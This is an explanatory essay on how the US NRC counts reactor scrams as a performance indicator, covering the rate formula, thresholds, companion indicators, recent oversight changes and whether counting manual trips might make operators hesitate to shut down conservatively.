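# Scram-count performance indicators and the risk of discouraging conservative manual trips

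## What is a scram, and why is it counted?

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by rapid insertion of its control rods. Regulators and industry bodies count each reactor's unplanned scrams as a rough measure of how well staff run and maintain the plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, counts both the scrams that operators start manually and those that the reactor's protection system starts automatically. Since the 1980s, critics have objected to counting manual scrams. They worry that an operator who sees something odd on the control panels and cannot tell what it means may wait, rather than shut the reactor down to be safe, if the shutdown will count against the plant.

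### How a reactor trips

A power reactor makes heat by a chain reaction in which neutrons split heavy nuclei such as uranium, and this splitting (fission) releases more neutrons that split further nuclei. Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons, so the chain reaction dies out when enough rods are in the core. In a pressurized water reactor, the more common of the two American designs, the rods hang above the core and drop when the magnets holding them lose current. The reference article *SCRAM* gives two to four seconds for all of them to go in. In a boiling water reactor, water pressure drives the rods up from below. Engineers and the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* use "scram" and "trip" for the same event.

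An automatic scram begins in the reactor protection system, which measures quantities such as neutron level, coolant pressure and coolant flow through the core. For each quantity, engineers fix a setpoint, the value at which the system trips the reactor without a human decision. Federal regulations in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) require a setting that lets automatic action correct the abnormal situation "before a safety limit is exceeded". A safety limit is a value the plant must not pass, so the setpoint lies between normal operation and that limit. The plant specification in the NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings* provides four instrument channels to monitor the chosen conditions. Designs of this kind commonly require two channels to agree, so that one faulty sensor neither trips the reactor nor prevents a trip.

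In a manual scram, an operator uses a control room switch to trip the reactor. The switch works at once, regardless of the instrument readings, and the rods go in just as they do in an automatic scram. Operators use it for quite different reasons. Some manual scrams are part of a planned shutdown, in which the crew lowers the power gradually and inserts the remaining rods as a last step. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's policy organisation, recommended clearer reporting guidance for these scrams (NEI, 2024).

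Other manual scrams follow from a written procedure. Plants keep procedures for foreseeable upsets, and many require the operator to trip the reactor under specified conditions, such as a particular pump stopping while reactor power is above a set level. The operator has to recognise that the condition is met but does not have to decide whether to trip.

In the remaining cases, the procedure leaves the decision to the crew. Suppose the flow of water to a steam generator (the vessel in which the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine) begins to falter. The water level is dropping but has not reached the setpoint for an automatic trip, and the procedure permits the crew to reduce power and try to restore the flow. The supervisor may judge that the crew will succeed, or may order a trip now. Tripping now loses electricity that the plant might have gone on selling, but leaves more water in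 the steam generator for the cooling that has to follow. A conservative manual trip is a scram of this kind, which an operator makes in doubt, before the automatic system acts and when no procedure strictly requires it. "Conservative" is used in the engineering sense of erring towards safety.

The line between required and discretionary trips is not sharp. A procedure may require the crew to trip if they "cannot maintain" a water level, but someone must judge when that is the case. Even when the automatic system itself is faulty, the federal rule leaves some discretion. As quoted in the NRC's guidance on setpoints, it requires the plant's owner to take "appropriate action, which may include shutting down the reactor". Between normal operation and the setpoint, then, there are conditions in which shutting down depends at least partly on how the control room crew interprets what they see.

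### A protective act and a warning sign

A scram stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay and warm the fuel, producing what is called decay heat. The training text *Decay Heat* puts it at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70. BASE's *decay heat*, a glossary entry by the German federal office for nuclear waste safety, gives about 5% for the first seconds. The figure depends on how long and at what power the reactor has run, and it falls with time, but on either estimate such a reactor has tens of megawatts of heat to remove just after shutdown. Once a coal or gas plant stops burning fuel, only the modest heat already stored in its hot components remains, according to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, calls the removal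 of decay heat the key factor in many accident scenarios.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the standard illustration. The reactor scrammed within seconds of the first upset, as it should have. A relief valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted hours after the chain reaction had stopped.

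After a scram, the turbine stops, pumps and valves change roles, and the crew must keep water moving past the fuel, using equipment that may include whatever failed before the scram. This nearly always goes well, but it places demands on safety systems and people, and each demand is an opportunity for a second failure. A manual scram places much the same demands on them as an automatic scram from the same power level.

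A scram follows some earlier event, such as a turbine fault, a loss of feedwater, a maintenance mistake or a lightning strike on the grid. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024) describes how a serious accident would have to develop. An initiating event upsets the plant, one or more of the systems meant to deal with it fail, and then several of the physical barriers around the radioactive material fail. Scrams come from the first stage of that sequence. Core damage is far too rare to be a useful measure of a particular plant's performance in a given year, but initiating events are common enough to count.

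A scram is therefore a protective action, and the need for it is often evidence that something at the plant was wrong. That evidence is less certain in a conservative manual trip, because the reading that worried the operator may turn out to have come from a bad sensor or from a disturbance that would have passed by itself, though nobody in the control room can know that beforehand.

### What an indicator is for, and who keeps it

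A performance indicator is a number that a plant reports regularly and that others compare with set thresholds. It lets a regulator with limited staff compare all plants on the same terms and see which ones are out of the ordinary. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives two reasons for treating scrams as a meaningful indicator of performance: events that disrupt a plant's stability can challenge its safety systems and operators, and scram data are objective, "generally not subject to interpretation".

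Four organisations collect scram figures or help set the rules for counting them. The NRC has the legal power to inspect plants, issue orders and suspend licences. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to promote good operation, and it sends teams to evaluate plants. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 to do similar work internationally. Both INPO and WANO have collected their own scram figures. NEI represents the industry in its dealings with the government and publishes the guideline that sets out what plants report and how they count it. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, NEI and the NRC produce this guideline jointly.

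Plants voluntarily submit their figures every quarter. The NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000) traces the arrangement to a proposal by the industry, which hoped for a more objective assessment. The NRC expected that good data would allow it to inspect less. The industry thus had a large part in designing the indicator, and both sides wanted it, although they later disagreed over manual scrams.

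The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how staff tested the present set of indicators before adopting it. They checked whether the indicators would sort 17 reactors in the same way as senior managers, who had already classed them as superior, average, declining or in serious trouble. Together, the indicators generally separated the poor plants from the superior ones but did less well with the average plants. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures, rather than scrams, matched the managers' judgements most closely. Those judgements were themselves open to dispute, so this is only weak evidence against the scram count, but it does suggest that the scram rate is one rough sign of performance among several.

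The same document lists six criteria the NRC wanted an indicator to meet. Most concern measurement, requiring the number to be objective, valid, and early enough to act on. One concerns behaviour, requiring that an indicator "would encourage appropriate licensee and NRC actions" (the licensee is the company that holds the plant's licence). The designers knew that people would respond to the numbers and intended this to happen.

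### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC uses the scram count as part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in April 2000. A count was attractive because it left little to opinion, whereas earlier schemes had relied heavily on the opinions of NRC staff. In *Reactor Oversight Process*, Lochbaum (2016) describes letter grades from the 1970s, under which Three Mile Island was getting B's shortly before its accident, and a later system of scores from 1 to 3 in which the worst score still meant "acceptable". Although Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, he ranks the present process far above its predecessors. Senior managers also kept a Watch List of troubled plants. The NRC records that many outsiders found the selection subjective and unpredictable, and that listing usually meant a shutdown of a year or two, at a cost of possibly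 $250 million to $500 million.

The process divides the NRC's concerns into seven cornerstones. Four cover the reactor: initiating events, mitigating systems (the equipment that responds to those events), barrier integrity and emergency preparedness. Two cover radiation doses, one for the public and one for workers, and the seventh is security. The scram count belongs to the initiating events cornerstone, along with a count of unplanned power changes and a separate count of scrams with complications.

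Each indicator has a colour. Green means that performance is within the expected range and the plant's owner can deal with any problems without extra attention from the NRC. White means that performance is outside the normal range but still acceptable to the NRC, with a minimal reduction in the safety margin. Yellow means a significant reduction in that margin, and red means an unacceptable loss, though some margin remains before the public faces undue risk. For scrams, the threshold between green and white identifies plants that are outliers from the industry norm, while the NRC based the two higher thresholds on calculations of accident risk.

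Inspectors' findings also receive colours, and the staff consider them together with the indicators. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, inspectors check that the reported figures are accurate and look at everything the indicators do not cover. The combined results place each reactor in one of five categories, and the NRC's response increases from routine inspection in the first to a required shutdown in the fifth. For 2025, Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the first category, five in the second and none in the other three.

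A scram therefore comes to the NRC's attention in two ways. It is added to the count, and Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a paper for NEI, notes that every unplanned scram also leads at least to a follow-up inspection. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a leaner oversight programme which, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The programme keeps the seven cornerstones, and the staff dropped the idea of replacing all the indicators at once and chose to review them one at a time. With fewer inspection hours, the NRC may come to rely more on the numbers that plants report.

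An inspector who follows up a manual scram can learn what the operator saw and conclude that tripping the reactor was the right thing to do, but the scram still counts toward the indicator. Lochbaum recounts that a fourth unplanned scram moved Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey from green to white in the second quarter of 2016. A manual trip over a reading that later proved harmless would have added just as much to the count.

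## How is the scram rate calculated, and what follows from a bad one?

Salem's colour changed because of a calculation that the NRC repeats for every reactor each quarter. The NRC multiplies the reactor's unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters, both manual and automatic, by 7,000, then divides by the reactor's critical hours over the same period. Critical hours are the hours in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction.

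scram rate = (unplanned scrams in four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours in four quarters)

Dividing by hours accounts for downtime, since a reactor that is idle for half the year has less opportunity to scram. The NRC chose 7,000 because a reactor working at 80% of its capacity accumulates about that many hours in a year (80% of 8,760 is 7,008), so the rate can be read as scrams per year of ordinary operation. Most American reactors now run for more of the year than that, so their rate is slightly lower than their scram count.

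The indicator is green up to 3.0 and white above that. A reactor with 8,000 critical hours and three scrams has a rate of 2.6, and a fourth raises it to 3.5. If a long refuelling outage has cut the hours to 6,500, three scrams already give a rate of 3.2.

| Unplanned scrams in four quarters | 4,500 critical hours | 6,500 critical hours | 8,000 critical hours | 8,760 critical hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
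| 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 (white) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.7 (white) | 3.2 (white) | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.2 (yellow) | 4.3 (white) | 3.5 (white) | 3.2 (white) |

The last column assumes a full year of uninterrupted operation, and even then four scrams are too many for a green rating. Salem Unit 2 therefore could not have stayed green after its fourth scram, however many hours it had run.

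The rate is meaningless when a reactor has run for very few hours, so NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) replaces it with "N/A" for any reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters. The owner still reports the scrams and the hours. The minimum also means that a single scram can never turn the indicator white, because one scram in 2,400 hours gives a rate of 2.9.

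Each scram counts toward the rate for four quarters. In the guideline's example, a sample reactor's count rises from two scrams in the second quarter of 1998 to six by the first quarter of 1999, and its rate rises from 1.9 to 5.1. A plant that has three scrams in one autumn spends much of the following year one scram away from white, however well it runs.

### Which scrams count

NEI defines a scram as the rapid addition of negative reactivity (anything that damps the chain reaction) "by any means", which includes both manual and automatic scrams. Only unplanned scrams count, meaning those that were not an intentional part of an operation or test that the crew was carrying out under a normal procedure. An unintended scram still counts even if the crew knew that its work might well trip the reactor.

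The guideline's examples of countable scrams include those caused by equipment failures, human error and false signals, and those required by an emergency or alarm-response procedure. They also include scrams the crew starts to avoid exceeding a time limit in the technical specifications, the part of the plant's licence that sets how long the reactor may run with particular equipment out of service. The formula doesn't account for the operator's reason, so a manual trip adds one to the total whether a procedure required it or a supervisor ordered it when in doubt.

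The guideline's exclusions are narrower. They cover scrams that are part of a test, trips of a reactor that is already subcritical (no longer sustaining a chain reaction), and lesser events such as a single rod dropping into the core. They also cover the manual scram that ends a planned shutdown, if the crew is following a normal operating procedure and has already reduced power to 35% or less. A shutdown required by the technical specifications is exempt on similar terms if the normal shutdown procedure ends in a manual scram.

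When a reactor has a problem, a crew with enough time can lower power under the normal procedure and trip the reactor at the end without adding to the scram rate. The scram counts if the crew decides it should not wait that long and trips the reactor sooner.

One exclusion in the guideline does favour precaution. It exempts shutdowns that a crew makes in anticipation of an external event, such as a tornado or a range fire that threatens the power lines. A trip made because of a reading the crew cannot explain still counts. This difference makes sense if the indicator is meant to measure how well people run the plant, since a strange reading may be evidence about that and a tornado is not. But it also shows that the rules can exempt a precautionary shutdown when its cause can be identified from outside.

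Plant owners have contested whether individual scrams should count. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* (2007), a collection of rulings on applying the guideline, includes a case from PSEG, the company that runs Salem. A dropped rod had made a reactor subcritical. A procedure then required the operators to insert the remaining rods, which they did by tripping the reactor. PSEG argued that the trip should not count because the indicator covers only scrams of a critical reactor, and it described tripping as a conservative way to insert the rods. The NRC's later log of rulings includes a February 2021 entry on a one-time exemption for scrams at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, which had been upgrading its turbine controls.

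The 2013 guideline was the seventh revision, and plants have used the eighth since 1 January 2025, according to the NRC. The basic definition of an unplanned scram seems unchanged, since the summary of changes that NEI (2024) presented to the NRC covered several other indicators but not that definition. NEI had wanted to add examples of manual scrams that are the normal end of a shutdown, such as one made after the crew has disconnected the generator from the grid. It removed them after the NRC raised questions, and deferred them to later workshops. The examples would have clarified how to treat routine shutdowns, but would not have exempted a trip that a crew makes in response to a developing fault. The NRC had already considered a different way of counting, and kept manual scrams in the count after the six-month pilot test described in NRC (2002).

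### Where the thresholds come from

The rate turns white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0. The NRC's technical basis document describes two quite different origins for these thresholds.

The NRC set the threshold of 3.0 statistically. Before the oversight process began, NEI supplied charts of the highest value that each plant had recorded, and the NRC picked a round figure that about 95% of plants stayed within. It preferred this simpler method to adding two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants were spread) to the industry average, because a few very bad plants would have raised both the average and the spread, making the threshold more lenient for everyone. A rate above 3.0 therefore means that a plant is unusual, but not necessarily that it is dangerous. As a check, staff put the threshold value into computer models of accidents, and the calculated frequency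 of core damage rose by less than one event per 100,000 years of reactor operation.

The NRC based the higher thresholds on those models, known as probabilistic risk assessments. Such a model starts with events that can upset the plant, assigns a frequency to each, and traces how pumps, valves and people might then fail until the core is damaged. The NRC and its contractors raised the scram frequency in thirteen models to see how much the calculated frequency of core damage increased, and NEI contributed results from twelve more. They set the white/yellow threshold at the scram rate that would add one core damage event per 100,000 reactor-years, and the yellow/red threshold at the rate that would add one per 10,000.

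Reaching that last figure takes about 25 scrams a year. Dividing the added risk by the number of scrams gives, very roughly, a few chances in a million of core damage per scram. The true figure varies a good deal between plants and depends on what else has failed, and the NRC acknowledges that its thresholds are generic. Still, by this estimate, a trip that turns out to have been unnecessary adds a small but nonzero risk.

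Chance also has a large effect on a count this low. If a reactor's scrams occur at random and average one a year over the long run, it will have four or more in about 2% of years, even with no change in how well people run it. At an average of two a year, the figure is about 14%. The NRC tried to allow for this variation when it set the first threshold, but a single white result is still not enough to distinguish a deteriorating plant from an unlucky one.

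The thresholds have not changed while the industry has improved. In its 2026 paper on revising inspections, the NRC reports that the average number of scrams a year since 2020 is roughly half that of the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. Indicators of all kinds left green 86% less often per year, on average, in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Every indicator that left green in the later period involved plant transients, the sudden disturbances that include scrams and unplanned changes of power. A plant manager who wants an all-green record is now most likely to lose it because of one of these indicators.

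### What a white indicator brings

A white indicator moves a reactor from the first of the NRC's five performance categories to the second, and the NRC no longer leaves the problem to the plant's owner. The indicator carries no fine and does not restrict the reactor's operation. Nuclear Engineering International describes the five reactors in the second category for 2025 as having one or two items of low safety significance to resolve.

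The NRC then carries out a supplemental inspection, in addition to its routine programme and the follow-up that every unplanned scram receives. Inspectors examine whether the owner understands why the scrams happened, has looked for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant, and has taken steps that will prevent more. An owner with a white scram rate therefore has to explain the scrams as a group, even if each had a separate cause and an inspector had already found the operators' response to each one sound.

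The NRC publishes the result in its *Quarterly Performance Summary*, which gives each plant's indicators by colour, with a W for white. The guideline requires the owner to attach a short explanation that the general public can understand, and to repeat it in later quarters as necessary. The NRC also posts its assessment letters online and holds a public meeting or other event about each plant every year. Green plants get the letters and the yearly event too, but a white indicator gives local newspapers, state officials and investors something to ask about.

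The NRC bills owners a little over $300 an hour for inspections, so a 100-hour supplemental inspection would cost about $30,000. By comparison, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that is idle for a day loses $960,000 in sales at $40 per megawatt-hour. The owner probably spends more on its own investigation and on preparing for the inspectors than on the fee. Even so, the direct cost of a white indicator is modest for a nuclear plant, and if managers worry about getting one, they are probably more concerned about reputation than the bill.

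Until 2026, several whites could together push a reactor into the third category, where the NRC's response is heavier. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' January 2026 decision to end this. Another white can no longer move a plant from the second category to the third, which lowers the stakes of any one scram.

Under the same decision, if an owner identifies a problem that inspectors would rate white, the NRC will still follow up on it but will no longer count it when assigning the reactor to a category. The commissioners made no such allowance for manual scrams, although a crew that trips the reactor before the automatic system acts has also caught a problem itself.

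### Two companion indicators

Operators who are worried about a reactor can often reduce its power instead of tripping it. A second indicator covers many of these cases. It counts unplanned power changes of more than 20% of full power, excluding scrams, that begin less than 72 hours after someone discovers a problem. The NRC again converts the count to a rate per 7,000 critical hours. The indicator turns white above 6.0. The NRC derived this threshold from industry data for 1995 to 1997 and lowered it from 8 in March 2000. There is no yellow or red threshold because the staff could not tie the indicator directly to risk, but they regard it as an early sign of trouble that may later appear in the scram rate.

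If the crew with faltering feedwater cuts power sharply instead of scramming, that also counts toward an indicator, but one that allows about twice as many events. At 8,000 critical hours, it takes seven power changes to turn that indicator white, compared with four scrams for the scram indicator.

A fixed cut-off of 20% also leads to disputes over borderline cases. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) describes a case at the Hatch plant in Georgia, where an automatic power reduction fell just short of the limit. Power then had to settle between about 78% and 82%, partly because xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up after such a reduction. The industry argued that these later movements should not count towards the 20%.

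The other companion indicator, unplanned scrams with complications, counts the scrams that did not go smoothly. After each unplanned scram, manual or automatic, plant staff work through a flow chart with six topics. They check whether the rods went in properly, whether the turbine tripped (or, in a boiling water reactor, whether pressure stayed under control), and whether the emergency electrical supplies had power. They also check whether emergency water injection started, whether the main feedwater remained available, and whether the crew needed further emergency procedures. If any answer is unfavourable, the scram counts as complicated. The indicator is a plain count over four quarters, and the second complicated scram turns it white. Like the indicator for power changes, it cannot go beyond white.

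This indicator replaced "Scrams with loss of normal heat removal" in July 2007. The older indicator counted scrams after which the plant lost its usual means of removing decay heat, in which the main feedwater pumps supply water and the condenser turns the steam back into liquid. Plant staff had trouble deciding which scrams qualified. The NRC notes that the older indicator generated many questions and two formal clarifications, and it covered three years of operation, so old events stayed in the count. Riti adds that it had raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions.

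Before adopting the replacement indicator, the NRC tested it on past events. Where the records were detailed enough to tell, the indicator identified every scram that the agency had classed as an accident precursor between 2003 and mid-2004, and every scram that had led to a special inspection from 2005 to mid-2006. On scram data from 1995 to 2000, it would have put about 5% of the industry in white. The indicator thus does fairly well at identifying the scrams that worried the NRC most, which the main scram rate does not separate from other scrams.

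### The proposal to drop the complications indicator

In April 2026 NEI proposed abolishing the complicated-scram indicator. Riti's paper argues that it adds nothing, because every complicated scram already counts in the main scram rate and gets an inspection, and serious ones get a fuller investigation. It also cites the effort that classification takes. Four of the eight questions that plants had sent to the NRC about the guideline since 2022 concerned this indicator, partly because the flow chart is a poor fit for some feedwater system designs. NEI also relies on a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, and a 2025 executive order, both of which call for leaner oversight.

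The proposal would keep manual scrams in the main count. Riti relies on this, stressing that the main indicator "already counts all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic". Some industry representatives objected to including manual scrams when the industry argued over these indicators in the early 2000s.

NEI is probably right that inspectors would learn of a complicated scram without the indicator, but the indicator still adds information that the scram rate lacks. Two plants with two scrams each can have the same scram rate even if one kept all its equipment working and the other lost its feedwater both times. Without the complications count, only the inspection reports would show the difference. Dropping that count would also remove the indicator that treats cautious trips more favorably. A crew that trips early, while most of the equipment still works, is more likely to have an uncomplicated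 scram, which the complications count leaves out but the scram rate counts in full.

The NRC does not appear to have decided. Benney's summary of the meeting on 23 April 2026 records only that the agency acknowledged receipt of the paper, along with another that would abolish an index of safety-system performance. The NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026), the notice for the 23 July meeting, still lists the status of the white papers on the agenda. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Public Meeting* (2026), for the next meeting on 24 September, had no agenda a month beforehand.

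Benney explains that NEI wrote its paper to support a comprehensive review of the indicators. The staff were planning that review when Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, sent the staff's first proposals to the commissioners in June 2025. By the time NEI's paper appeared, the staff had dropped the review and decided to take the indicators one at a time. According to the NRC, the review lost its appeal soon after it began, when the industry pointed out that the agency already had access to plant data that it could use to direct inspections without creating new indicators. An NRC commissioner, who had hoped for a common approach to existing reactors and new designs, called the change "a missed opportunity". The commissioners approved a replacement plan in March that concentrates on inspections (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

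That plan does change how the NRC checks the figures. The staff proposed to end the separate procedure for verifying performance indicators and move its main elements into other inspections, because inspectors using it had found few errors and very few of those had affected a plant's category. The new procedures were due to take effect on 1 July 2026. Inspectors now have more freedom to choose which numbers to verify, but the formula, its thresholds and its equal treatment of manual and automatic scrams are unchanged.

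## How could a count make an operator hesitate?

A manual trip counts as much as an automatic one, so a crew that trips the reactor when in doubt raises a number that its company would rather keep low. The decision usually belongs to the shift supervisor, the senior operator in charge of the control room, and a number in an NRC table can make that person hesitate only if others convey that it matters. Critics of the count have described pressure passing from the regulator through executives and plant managers to the crew. The evidence for this is good at the upper levels but thin at the lower ones.

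### From the published number to the control room

The NRC publishes each reactor's scram rate and sends extra inspectors when the rate turns white, so executives have reason to watch it. In the 1980s, before this indicator existed, NRC staff also criticised plants in writing for their scrams. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) includes a letter from Zack Pate, the president of INPO, citing a review of 61 recent NRC assessments of plants, 37 of which mentioned automatic scrams. In one, NRC staff asked for more management attention to reducing trips. In another, they counted 16 trips at a plant with two reactors, more than twice as many as in the previous period, and concluded that the owner's efforts to reduce them seemed to have failed. Taylor, who then ran the NRC's staff, denied that such remarks amounted to widespread misuse of the figures.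 Still, an executive who read them would almost certainly have learned that the NRC wanted fewer scrams.

The trade press added to this. According to Pate, a regional head of the NRC told the commissioners in December 1988 about the high number of scrams at one reactor, and the newsletter *Inside NRC* then cited those scrams as the reason the NRC had put the reactor on its list of problem plants. The newsletter may have oversimplified the NRC's reasons, but listing was so costly that executives still had cause to worry about scrams.

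Executives in turn set targets, and the industry did this on its own initiative. In 1985 INPO asked companies to set goals for each reactor on a common set of indicators, including unplanned automatic scrams, in the hope that comparing results would spur "healthy competition". Pate wrote that INPO dealt mainly with senior executives and deliberately avoided stressing the numbers to middle managers, operators and technicians. INPO also left manual scrams out of the data it published. These precautions suggest that INPO took seriously the risk of pressure reaching operators, but they cannot show what plant managers with targets to meet told their staff.

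The way the NRC sets its thresholds may create pressure before a plant reaches them. The NRC explains in its inspection manual that the thresholds leave owners a margin to correct problems before the regulator gets more involved. A manager who uses this margin as intended will start asking about scrams after the second or third, while the indicator is still green.

Money may also link a scram count to an operator's hesitation. State commissions, which set the prices that many utilities may charge, had begun to reward or penalise companies for the performance of their reactors. Chilk (1990), in *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*, circulated a draft in which the NRC's commissioners objected to some of these schemes. They objected to short measuring periods and to sharp thresholds, under which a company that just missed an output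 target might have to bear most or all of the cost of replacement power. Either could tempt a company to keep a reactor running when it needed maintenance. The commissioners also objected to basing rewards on the NRC's own indicators or assessment scores, because an owner might then work on the score and neglect the underlying problem. Yet they believed that the schemes had little influence on safety. The NRC issued the final version in July 1991 as *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991).

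The draft concerns money that reaches the company. That money may also affect the bonuses of executives, plant managers or shift supervisors. This is a supposition, but a reasonable one, since companies commonly pay managers by results. A bonus for high output would put somewhat different pressure on a supervisor than a bonus for few scrams, and only the scram bonus would depend on how the NRC counts scrams.

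After a trip, the supervisor also has to explain the decision, since the NRC follows up every unplanned scram. This review may or may not discourage manual trips. A reviewer can ask why the crew tripped, praise the crew for tripping, or ask why it waited so long. The review also doesn't depend on the indicator, because inspectors could still follow up each manual scram if the NRC stopped counting them.

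Everything else depends on the supervisor's own state of mind, which is also the link with the least support. Pate feared a "mind-set" in which plant staff regard any scram as a black mark. A draft paper for an industry task force, attached to the minutes in Spector (2000), *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*, raises the possibility that an operator might hold back from a manual scram "to avoid exceeding a performance threshold". Both are conjectures. Pate knew of several recent events in which operators had been slow to trip, but conceded that he could not directly attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC.

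He did, however, describe a case in which pressure over a different number affected plant staff. An NRC regional office had pressed one station to reduce its backlog of maintenance work orders. Staff became reluctant to submit new requests, and when INPO's evaluators visited, an exceptionally large share of the defects they noticed were missing from the work order system. The account covers only one unnamed station and comes from an organisation arguing its own case. It is also easier to leave a leaking valve off a list than to leave a reactor running when it may be in trouble, because the supervisor's own safety and licence are at stake in the second case. The example shows that a regulator's interest in a number can change what people on the plant floor do, but not that it changes the decision to trip a reactor manually.

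### The decisions a count can change

The count can make a difference only for conservative manual trips, where the crew may properly choose between tripping and waiting. An operator cannot prevent an automatic scram by hesitating once the measured value has passed its setpoint. A trip that a procedure clearly requires also leaves little room for choice, because an operator who skips it breaks a written rule and the plant's recorders will show it.

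Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Figures in Spector's attachments show 178 scrams at power in 1998 and 1999, of which 67 were manual. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running tally based on NRC event reports, lists 779 scrams since 2011, of which 315 were manual. Roughly two in five scrams are manual, but the discretionary share is smaller because procedures required some of the manual trips. Neither tally can include trips that crews considered but decided against.

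The causes of the 1998–1999 scrams suggest that crews often have some time to think. Two thirds of the scrams (120) began outside the reactor's own systems, in equipment such as the turbine, feedwater pumps, condenser and generator. A generator fault may trip the plant at once, but a failing pump or a condenser slowly losing vacuum can give a crew several minutes to try a remedy.

Even when a procedure specifies the condition for a trip, a reluctant supervisor can take longer to conclude that it has been met. Pate also worried that technicians might calibrate instruments less conservatively to avoid spurious trips. In that case the count would affect automatic scrams too, without any decision by control room operators.

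### A simple decision model

Suppose a crew sees an ambiguous reading and must either trip now or wait. A trip costs C, which covers lost generation, equipment wear and the small risk that accompanies any scram. If the scram counts toward the indicator, it costs a further m in inspections, explanations and reputation. Waiting leads to serious damage with probability p, at a cost of L. It leads to an automatic scram with probability q, in which case the plant still bears the cost of a scram.

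With a total-scram indicator, which counts manual and automatic scrams alike, the expected costs are:

trip now: C + m

wait: pL + q(C + m)

The operator does better to trip when the first is smaller than the second, that is, when

pL > (1 − q)(C + m).

The factor (1 − q) appears because a trip now adds to the plant's costs only if the plant would otherwise have escaped a scram. With an automatic-only indicator, tripping now costs just C, while waiting costs the same as before. The condition becomes

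pL > (1 − q)C − qm.

For illustration, let L = 1,000, C = 20, m = 10 and q = 0.5. If nobody counts scrams, m does not apply, and the operator trips the reactor when the chance of serious damage exceeds 1.0%. A total count raises this threshold to 1.5%, and an automatic-only count lowers it to 0.5%.

Without a count, a crew that puts the danger at 1.2% trips, because the loss is 20 from tripping and 12 + 10 = 22 from waiting. Under a total count, the same crew waits, even though the reading and the danger are unchanged, because the loss is now 30 from tripping and 12 + 15 = 27 from waiting. A crew that puts the danger at 5% trips with or without the count, and one that puts it at 0.1% waits either way. This total count changes the decision only for crews whose estimate falls between 1.0% and 1.5%.

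The penalty may be larger for a plant that is one scram away from a white indicator, because its managers will care more about the next scram. Setting m = 40 for such a plant raises the threshold under a total count to 3.0%. Under an automatic-only count, the crew does better to trip the reactor even when it is certain that nothing is wrong (p = 0). Tripping carries a loss of 20, while waiting risks an automatic scram that would count and carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 60 = 30.

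| Cost of a counted scram (m) | No count | Total-scram indicator | Automatic-only indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.05% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 3.0% | trips even at p = 0 |

*The chance of serious damage above which the operator trips, with L = 1,000, C = 20 and q = 0.5.*

A total count encourages waiting and an automatic-only count encourages tripping, and their thresholds differ by m/L for any value of q. A total count multiplies the no-count threshold by 1 + m/C. This factor does not depend on L or q, so the dispute over how much the count matters is largely about the size of m relative to C.

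The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Real crews do not put percentages on a reading. They can check it again a minute later, and because that may settle the doubt, waiting is more attractive than it is in the model. They can also cut power without tripping. They are trained to put safety first, and a supervisor who misses a necessary trip faces personal consequences that would not appear in a company's accounts. The model also assumes that one person bears L, C and m, although L falls partly on the public, C on the owner, and m on whoever has to answer for the indicator. A supervisor who cares more about m than C would hesitate more than the table suggests, while the count would hardly affect one who fears L above all else.

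### Goodhart, Campbell and the unmeasured task

The worry about scrams is a case of a more general problem, which economists and psychologists had described before the NRC adopted its indicators. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, describes the origin of Goodhart's law. Around 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable relationship between the quantity of money in Britain and incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as a reason for dropping direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down, in his view largely because banks without those controls competed for deposits in a new way. In 1975 he stated the lesson in a joking footnote to a conference paper: when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The analysis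 behind the footnote is in Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

Badly run reactors tend to scram more often, so a low scram count is a sign of a good plant. That remains true if companies reduce scrams by replacing unreliable valves and training their maintenance staff. But the count also falls if crews keep a reactor running through faults that they would once have tripped it for. A low count is then a less reliable sign of a good plant, because the total doesn't show why scrams fell.

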